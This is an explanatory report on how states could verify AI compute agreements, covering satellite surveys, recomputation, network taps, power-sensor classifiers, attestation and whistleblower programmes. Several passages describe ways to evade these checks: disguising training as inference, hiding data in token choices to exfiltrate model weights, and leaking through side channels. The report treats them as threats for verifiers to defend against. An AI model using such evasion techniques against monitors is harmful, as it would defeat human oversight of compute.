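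Outsiders may not know who owns the chips they are counting. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, one and a half times Horinger's total, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### What heat can add

Thermal images could make the dates more precise. At Horinger, Epoch AI's observations before and after one building's start were more than two months apart. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images that measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres and, the company says, often show a site starting up days or weeks before the public announcement. SatVu has an interest in making this claim, but its physical basis is sound because a working data centre has to get rid of its heat. DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of SatVu satellites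 could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

Frequent heat measurements would show when a site was busy, which is useful because capacity can stand idle. ABC Color cites an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that average use of AI processors in China's computing centres was below 30%. But heat does not reveal what the chips are computing. A steady load could be training rather than a chatbot, which would presumably be less busy at night, but it could also be a recommender system. ChinaTalk points out that those on Chinese video and shopping platforms run around the clock with little overnight drop.

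### How complete the surveys are

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The database covered 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that it had captured 10% to 20% of the total.

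Part of the missing share is sites that Epoch AI chose not to include in its database. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that the database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW, with a lower minimum outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find, but together they account for a significant amount of power.

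That minimum is high compared with the invented rule on training runs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) lists 403 large American data centres, checked against satellite images. The median site had a capacity of 36 MW, including cooling. If about 30 MW of this went to computing hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the site would hold the equivalent of 35,000 H100s and could complete a 10^26 run in under three months. Many of these buildings would need changes to cool such dense hardware, but a survey of the largest sites would still miss many places capable of crossing the threshold.

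### What chip sales and electricity data add

Observers can use chip sales to estimate how much hardware is still unaccounted for. Epoch AI calculates its coverage figure by dividing the compute found at known sites by an estimate of all the compute that chip makers have sold. It also calculates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A year later, its database had expanded to 99 sites, but their total capacity was 20.4 gigawatts, too little to run all those chips.

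Sales and production data can also set an upper limit on the chips a country could have, wherever they are. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This is useful to a government worried about a large secret programme, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

China's total AI computing capacity is still uncertain. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* gives the official figure for June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chinese users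 rent about 1 million of those abroad, which leaves 3.6 million. Part of the gap is probably due to the figures' different dates, since the official total grew by 177% in a year.

Rented chips are particularly hard to track because a satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia does not show that a Chinese company is using it. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing power unless it requires something like identity checks on customers. Estimates based on demand don't depend on knowing where the chips are, but they involve a good deal of guesswork. ChinaTalk estimated Chinese business demand at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, with a possible range of 20,000 to 70,000.

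Electricity data has a similar weakness, because a site's capacity does not show how much power it actually uses. Guidi and colleagues estimate that the 403 sites on their list consumed between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year, depending on how heavily operators used them. That is 56% to 82% of the national total for large sites, as derived from International Energy Agency figures. Meter readings would remove much of this uncertainty, but a foreign observer would normally need the host country or its grid operator to supply them.

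### The chance of finding an undeclared site

Coverage gives a crude first estimate of the chance of detection. If an undeclared site were as likely to appear in Epoch AI's database as the average unit of compute, the chance of finding it would be 46%, with the same range of 30% to 79%. Under the deterrence formula above, 46% would be enough to deter cheating with Gan's illustrative payoffs, which require 32%, but not enough to deter a state that stood to gain as much from cheating as it would lose if caught.

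A detection rate based on sites that companies publicised is probably too high for secret ones. Epoch AI's researchers find many sites because somebody announced them, and a government running a secret programme would not announce its sites. The Federation of American Scientists' report also concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

On the other hand, Epoch AI leaves out many sites by choice, and an intelligence agency could search far more thoroughly. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio, Epoch's researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In Mississippi, knowing only the county, they found an Amazon site by looking for freshly cleared land and buildings like ones they had seen in Indiana.

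If two independent searches each had a 46% chance of finding a site, at least one would find it 71% of the time. Repeated searches should help, but by less than this, because whatever caused the first search to miss a site may cause the second to miss it too. A better test would give searchers a region containing sites known only to the organisers, and count the sites they found and the ordinary buildings they wrongly reported.

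Data centres take long enough to build that searchers have several chances to spot them. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites tracked by Epoch AI take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. At Colossus 2, which was faster, land clearing began beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first group of chips was running by October, less than eight months later. Even that build gave far more warning than a training run of a few days would.

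### Agreements that outside observation could support

Outside observers can tell roughly how large a known site is and whether a state is building another, so they could help check compliance with a ban on new data centres above a given size. Suppose the limit were 500 MW of IT power and the verifier estimated a new site at 700 MW, 1.4 times the limit. If Epoch AI's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the verifier could be about 90% confident that the site broke the rule. A site at exactly 500 MW would be estimated at above 700 MW about one time in ten, so the verifier would still want a second source before accusing the state. Some sites of 550 or 600 MW would escape detection, but small violations matter less under a size limit than under a complete ban.

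Outside observation worked on a small scale at Colossus 1. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, it began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. The observers succeeded because the permit set a number, the turbines stood outdoors, and local authorities had power over the company. A treaty could reproduce the first two conditions more easily than the third.

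States could also exchange lists of their large sites and check these against images. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst acknowledges that the developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", so a treaty would need to define each stage of construction.

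A ban on new sites would slow growth but leave existing capacity in place, including sites that can finish a 10^26 run in days. It would also need regular tightening as owners installed better chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten. If both trends continued, the compute available at a fixed power limit would double about every two years.

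A limit on training runs, or a rule that certain runs need a safety test, applies to what the chips are computing, so a verifier would need evidence from the chips or from the network that connects them.

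## Technical tests of checking what a data centre computes

Suppose the operator of a 30,000-chip cluster declares that it "served model M all week and trained nothing". The verifier can check the claim about serving M by sampling the logged answers and testing whether M produces them. But even if all the logged answers are genuine, they cannot rule out undeclared activity, such as training.

Engineers have proposed four main kinds of evidence. Recomputation repeats part of the declared work on another machine. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Sensors measure the physical effects of computing, such as power use. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs.

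| | Recomputation | Network taps | Sensors | Attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it records | Questions, answers and settings | Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving | Power use and similar readings | The chip's identity and software |
| Who holds the record | The operator | The verifier has the fingerprints, the operator has the data | The verifier | The operator, who passes it on |
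| What the verifier compares | The logged answer and a repeated one | The fingerprint and the data produced later | The readings and those of known workloads | The statement and a list of approved software |
| What stays secret | Weights and user data, if the repeat takes place in a sealed room | The data itself | Weights and data, but not how busy the chips are | Weights and data |
| What the verifier must trust | The machine that repeats the work | The tap, and the guards who watch for other cables | The sensor and its wiring | The chip's maker |

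### Repeating a sample of the work

To make recomputation possible, the operator logs every question the cluster received, the answer it gave, and the settings that produced it. Repeating all of this would take a second cluster, so the verifier picks segments at random, as inspectors could with a list of chips. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

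1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting the fraud. That chance does not depend on the size of the log, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. Detecting a smaller share of false records takes more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total.

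The smallest fraction of chips that matters depends on the size of the fleet. One per cent of 30,000 chips is 300, and on the assumptions used earlier they would need 26 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. One per cent of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is 17,400, which could finish the same run in 166 days. But the operator would have to get through 23 weekly audits in that time, each with a 95% chance of exposing the cheating. Sampling therefore favours the verifier, provided the log covers everything the chips did and the operator cannot alter it after learning which segments the verifier wants.

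Each check also has to be very reliable. If it wrongly failed an honest operator once in a hundred times, that operator would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300 checks. With one error in 10,000, the chance is 97%.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A chip running a model may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its design, its software and how many users' questions it is handling at once. The difference in the total is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter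 and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely word.

A dishonest operator could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding. Karvonen and colleagues propose a statistical test to address this. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the operator uses a random seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier feeds the finished answer through M in a single pass and works out which token M should have chosen at each point. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer. Because the verifier works from the operator's text at each point, one harmless mismatch does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. The verifier then scores how far each token falls short of its own choice and averages the scores over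 many tokens.

The experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, running on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting this is useful because a compressed model needs less computing power, which would leave the operator with spare chips. A subtler change, which lowered the precision of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

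The test was weaker when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of honest set-up at once. In that case, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the 30-billion-parameter model's answers, though it could when both sides used the same chips and software. The method adds no overhead for the operator, because the ordinary output serves as the evidence.

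Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, thinks a verifier can require exact matches instead of allowing a statistical tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs matched in every bit if they used the same chip model, software, weights and division of work between chips. Rounding also depends on how many requests a chip handles together. This number changes constantly, but the operator can log it as one extra number per step. Truly random results appeared only with certain software for models compressed to integers.

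The verifier does not need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In tests, it correctly predicted every bit of the chips' results. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered a complete pass through it. The software is a proof of concept, and making it fast is still an engineering problem. If the approach works for much larger models, rounding errors will help the verifier detect false claims about the chip or software, because the errors in the output would not match the claim.

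An operator could also make the chips add in a fixed order. One implementation reduced throughput by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system generates tokens normally, recomputes them with fixed-order addition before releasing them, and goes back to redo them if the results differ.

Small mismatches also matter because, if the verifier accepts more than one token at some points, the operator can hide information in the choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much could escape this way. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the paper's check reduced the information that could be hidden to less than 0.5%, with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. In its example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

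A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), presents a test that lets the verifier check after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. Some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 responses. An attacker might find it impractical to steal a whole model at that rate but could still steal a small secret.

Slowing theft is an easier goal than preventing hidden training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three standards for verification. The author would need verification to meet at least one of them before being confident that it substantially slowed training. The first is recomputation that cuts hidden capacity below 0.01%, the second is for the verifier to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, and the third is for other checks to account for more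 than 95% of the computation. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. If the percentages are comparable, the 0.5% measured in the theft experiment is up to 50 times too high for the first standard. Exact recomputation could in principle close that gap.

### Recomputing a training run

Operators of other clusters would declare training runs within the agreed limit. Proof-of-learning extends recomputation to these runs. The developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained weights, called a checkpoint, and records the data used between checkpoints. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results.

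Repeating parts of a training run takes much more computing than repeating a chatbot's answers. If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour during a 96-day run on 30,000 chips, there would be 2,304 segments, and repeating 300 of them would take 13% as much computing as the run itself. Saving every ten minutes would reduce this to about 2%, but the checkpoints for a model with a trillion parameters would then take up about 28 petabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

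A verifier who only needs to know the approximate size of the run needs fewer checks. Checking 29 segments would give a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified a tenth of the segments. With hourly checkpoints, that would be 1.3% of the run.

The recomputation experiments described above tested only inference. Training is also harder than inference to monitor from the network, according to MIRI's working paper on verification. A few hundred chips can run inference as a self-contained unit, but a training run may connect all the chips in a cluster, so the verifier must either treat the cluster as one unit or tap the very fast links inside it.

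### Checking that the log is complete

Recomputation could confirm every answer in the log and still miss a training run that was never logged. Network taps address this indirectly by making it hard to move the results of hidden work out of the cluster.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device sits on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. It converts the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes and cannot practically be used to reconstruct it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and must produce any part the verifier later requests. The operator fails the test if the data is missing or does not match its hash, and must explain any data that the declared work could not have produced.

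The operator also has reasons to be suspicious, since a rival's device is reading the traffic. A glass splitter therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The device also adjusts details such as the timing of the traffic, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust, but somebody must watch the building for any other cable or radio link that bypasses the taps.

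The operator could easily store the data that crosses the cluster's edge. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of packaging for each token that a chatbot sends, so a cluster that produced a million tokens a second would send out some 17 terabytes a day. Links between chips carry far more. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on one of these links could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The tap would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately, but it would record the computation much more directly.

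Ordinary network taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, according to MIRI's paper. The tap for an AI agreement still exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Wiping the chips' memory would also limit what hidden work could achieve, because a training run has to store its partly trained weights. The verifier makes the operator fill the memory with data that takes a long time to calculate, then asks for the contents of random locations. The operator must answer by a deadline that leaves enough time to read the data but not to recalculate it. Correct answers within the deadline therefore show that the new data fills the memory, leaving almost no room for anything else.

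Amodo, a hardware engineering company in Sheffield, tested memory wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. It also measured how fast a server with H200 chips could generate the data for a wipe. From these tests, *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours including the disks. This is too slow for a wipe every few minutes, and the chips cannot serve users during a wipe. Amodo plans to study partial wipes and data centres that keep the disks separate from the chips.

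### Power and other physical sensors

During inference, when a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training and inference therefore tend to use power and memory in different patterns.

Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single H200 GPU from outside the chip. A classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a classifier trained on the other disguises still detected at least 99% of the training workloads. Gargiulo describes these attacks as initial insights,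 not a full test against an adversary.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, taken once a second, to detect training. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, missing 1.1% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

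Taking these readings does not measurably slow the chips. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari cite another system that identified types of inference with a detailed profiling tool, which increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier and then improving it. They devised 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but detection fell below 90% for five families, and accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier did well for a method that costs almost nothing to run, but a state with time to practise would presumably concentrate on the disguises that worked.

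False alarms are the other limitation. If 10,000 servers were all serving M, a 3.06% error rate would flag about 300 of them. Those flags are a reasonable way to decide which logs to examine first, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a government. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, argues that an early warning system should rely mainly on classification, while Baker and colleagues treat it as coarse and supplementary. The experiments support using it for warnings if a more exact check follows.

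Built-in readings come from a chip that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari assume extra hardware that prevents tampering. An external sensor avoids this problem, but so far the evidence for it comes from one chip, whereas a meter on a whole building would record thousands at once, possibly doing different jobs.

Network traffic may also indicate what a data centre is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a medium feasibility rating to classifying work by the traffic between chips in a server, but notes that training and inference may look alike because both spread work across the chips. It gives a low rating to judging a job by the number of chips it uses, because a state could split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

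### Attestation and confidential computing

The chip signs a statement with a secret key, as in the location checks described earlier, but the statement also includes a hash of the software the chip has loaded. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against a list of approved programs. Confidential computing builds on this by creating a protected area on the chip for private work. An outsider can then also verify which code is running inside that area, as explained in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

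For the example declaration, attestation could show that each chip had loaded the approved serving program and model M, without anyone repeating the work. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such technology good enough today for verifying computations that are not very sensitive, on a limited scale. It expects that verifying extremely sensitive computations will require serious investment in data centre security.

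Attestation is difficult between rival states because somebody has to vouch for the chip. A Chinese verifier at an American site would have to trust Nvidia, and an American verifier at a Chinese site might have to trust Huawei. MIRI's paper recommends that the field largely stop trying to make AI chips or general-purpose processors that both rivals can trust. It cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the material inside it while leaving its layout intact, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Attestation therefore seems better suited to a national regulator, or to allies, than to the United States and China.

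### Cankaya's design

A June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya combines network taps with recomputation. For example, a user might send M a question, and the verifier might later decide to check the answer.

1. The question enters the cluster through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting its content.
2. Both sides store the hashes. The operator recalculates them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else, keeps the data, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
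3. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre, along with the details needed to reproduce the rounding.
4. The room contains at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes, runs M again and applies the agreed rules.
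5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through a relay that the operator controls and the verifier can monitor. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Even chips that their own side does not fully trust can do the heavy computing. A small, simple device gives such a chip the question but not the operator's claimed answer. Without that answer, the chip cannot fake a match and has to do the work.

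MIRI's paper acknowledges that, although the confidential data never leaves the data centre, the verifier's machines process weights and user data there, and a leak of only a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could reveal one bit by giving a wrong verdict and blocking the result, so the two sides would agree on how many such faults to tolerate. They would also need a way to tell a malfunction from cheating. Otherwise, a side that cheated could blame every mismatch on a technical fault, or a run of real faults could destroy the agreement.

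The operator might also try to send information past the taps, for example by radio or along the power lines. The design is meant to keep these leaks below about a kilobit a second, because eliminating them would be much harder. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion parameters would take around 500 years, but sending a page of text would take less than half a minute.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the isolated room, but they are slow. Proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100. Only a sample of requests would need to be proved, however, and 100 such chips could prove about 11,000 a day. MIRI calculates that if all those proofs succeeded, the verifier of a 200,000-chip fleet could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not yet reproduce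 the chips' rounding, so their results would not exactly match the logged ones.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also fit existing data centres and take weeks or months to deploy. These are goals for a system that nobody has yet fully built. The unsolved problems include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much of a real data centre's traffic an operator could explain.

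### Prototypes and who has tested them

Two companies are trying to use these methods outside the laboratory. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' test on a rack of H200s. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* in August 2026 that the company was still building the pilot. He suggested that Britain's AI Security Institute review it and perhaps try to disguise training as inference. Amodo's posts about the pilot do not name a funder.

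Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing equipment in two servers with a total of 16 H100s. The servers belong to an unnamed government-funded research institute and will run live workloads during the tests, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The system combines attestation with power and network readings and checks the results against a signed list of declared jobs. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that Lucid's software is meant to give outsiders a yes-or-no answer.

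Over 18 months, Lucid Computing hopes to use power consumption to estimate the amount of computing to within 10%, detect chips that have been moved, notice network traffic above an approved limit and fix any serious security flaws. The host institute, not Lucid, controls the attacks on the system. Its testers plan them without showing Lucid first, and the agreement requires publication of the results even if the system fails. The testers' independence makes this trial more demanding than one in which researchers attack their own work.

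| | On a bench | In a working data centre | Against a determined opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing answers | Models with up to 30 billion parameters | Amodo's pilot, unfinished in August 2026 | Only attacks by the researchers themselves |
| Recognising training from power and similar readings | One chip measured from outside, up to eight through built-in readings | Power readings planned at Lucid's site | Only disguises by the researchers themselves |
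| Taps that both sides can trust | A design | Ordinary taps only | No results yet |
| Memory wiping | A hobbyist computer and speed tests on H200s | No results yet | No results yet |
| Attestation | Built into current Nvidia chips | In limited use for less sensitive work | Lucid's tests to come |

Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, and that nobody has solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that workers installed each one correctly. Its system cannot detect work on undeclared chips that lack the equipment. Lucid reports that Amodo's progress review rates the security of recomputation servers, tap installation and the physical security of sites as "not on track", and adversarial testing of recomputation as not started.

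Very few people work on these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss ways for outsiders to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on verification, and that total spending on technical research for international agreements has been below £15 million. He is seeking government support for his own industry, so he has an interest in describing it as neglected, but the small size of both pilots fits his estimate.

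Milton also cites a precedent for testing under more realistic conditions. Around 1990, Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He proposes similar exercises in British data centres, with national security experts trying to defeat the equipment. These exercises could test the guards, cabling and inspectors' access as well as the electronics, and Britain could begin them without another country's agreement.

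## Studies of whether a complete verification system could work

Current pilots test a few techniques on a handful of servers. An agreement between states would need many techniques that cover one another's gaps across millions of chips, and nobody has built such a system. Four studies have examined on paper whether one could work.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI wrote the earliest of these studies, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in 2024. They reviewed the literature, consulted experts and rated methods for three example goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a safety test examined the right model. They assume that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars, and that worldwide political will would be comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September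 2001. Given that much political will, they are hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often work without technology that has yet to be developed.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each method they considered. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones today. Harack and colleagues think that within a few years states could verify agreements on rules for data centres, even under unfavourable conditions. In the newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers draw lessons from past cooperation. They are more cautious, concluding that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies.

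The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people wrote them. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's study and Harack's, and Scher also worked on Harack's.

### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims. If all four are true, the state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, by which they mean using thousands of high-end chips for several months.

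| Claim to verify | Example of a violation it would expose |
| --- | --- |
| The state did the computing it declared | A training run declared as a chatbot service |
| The declared models, data and code follow the rules | An openly declared model that skipped its safety test |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | A training run missing from the logs |
| No other large collection of chips exists | A cluster in an unlisted warehouse |

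A verification system is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose a verifier would catch nine in ten false declarations, skipped tests and unlogged runs, but only three in ten hidden clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would hide a cluster, so the detection rate would be 30%, and improving the other checks, such as recomputation, would not raise it. Some agreements need fewer checks. A limit on how many chips a state may own, for example, requires a verifier to look for undeclared chips but not to find out what the declared ones are used for.

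Baker and colleagues then group the most promising methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims. Three are technical layers, consisting of security features inside the chips, network taps, and power sensors backed by recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, only 1.6% of violations would escape all six. In practice, the layers' failures would often be related. For example, a state that confined a violation to 20 loyal engineers might defeat whistleblowing, interviews, and much of the intelligence effort.

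The layers can also strengthen each other. An underwater data centre would be hard to find by satellite, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report it. Bypassing a chip's security features might require specialists, and one academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A verifier could probably identify most of the leading ones and offer them a safe way to report violations.

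When evidence from different layers conflicts, the verifier can respond without making an accusation. It could ask for an explanation, then step up chip sampling and staff interviews at the suspect site. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary pause of the cluster.

### What whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can add

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, mostly leaving out the people who build data centres or supply parts. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

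1 − 0.99^287 = 94%.

If only 20 people knew about a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 18%. If the state chose them carefully enough to lower each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance would be 2%. The method therefore depends on how many people a violation requires, which nobody has measured for a secret state programme.

The UN's advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms, and Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme might operate. An encrypted message is little help to an engineer whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is under a camera, so they suggest that the verifier secure a building near the workplace and that all relevant employees visit it regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time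 so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

An employee could use a guarded computer to read the employer's declarations about the employee's own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would extract only a hash, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declaration that the state had submitted. Even an engineer who knew nothing about a treaty violation could then notice that something declared as a chatbot service was in fact the training run they had worked on.

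A state might send impostors or leave out the people who know the most. The verifier could check the visitors against publications and social media, and question them about the work they claimed to do. Bringing in every employee of the largest suppliers would be impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what employees may disclose, so that reporting a violation would not reveal algorithms.

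Financial rewards might encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, at 10% to 30% of the fines their information helped bring about. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum, and pay only for allegations that someone else could confirm, which would discourage invented ones. But exposing a secret government programme is riskier than reporting financial fraud, because an engineer who does so may be charged with treason and lack the recourse to courts that a banker has.

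Interviews could catch employees who do not intend to reveal anything. The verifier would ask several people about the same work, within an agreed list of subjects, and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make this more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can work without the inspected state's consent and may learn about undeclared sites. States with weaker agencies might rely on the inspected state's rivals, such as the United States to monitor China and China to monitor the United States. But an agency often cannot show its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

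The studies differ most over how far to rely on these methods. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear but still count them as full layers of verification. Harack and colleagues would use them alongside other methods but would not let an agreement depend on them, because they are unreliable and expose secrets. This last position is safer for a treaty between rivals. But people-based methods need no new hardware, so they might be most of what a verifier has in the first months of an agreement.

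Automation could weaken checks that rely on insiders. If AI agents do most of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is for, although managers and construction workers would remain as possible sources. Developers could train the agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that intended to cheat could remove that training, but it would need someone to do so, and that person could disclose it.

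### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues want their conclusions to survive bad luck, so they assume four things that would make verification harder:

1. Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.
2. Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable models.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
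4. Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Scattered training and better algorithms increase the number of places a verifier has to watch. Secret uses limit what the verifier may see there. The study's verdicts on six example agreements are:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
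| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away chips or knowledge must accept some risk of misuse. Pooling is easier because a shared institution normally tells its members how it uses their contributions.

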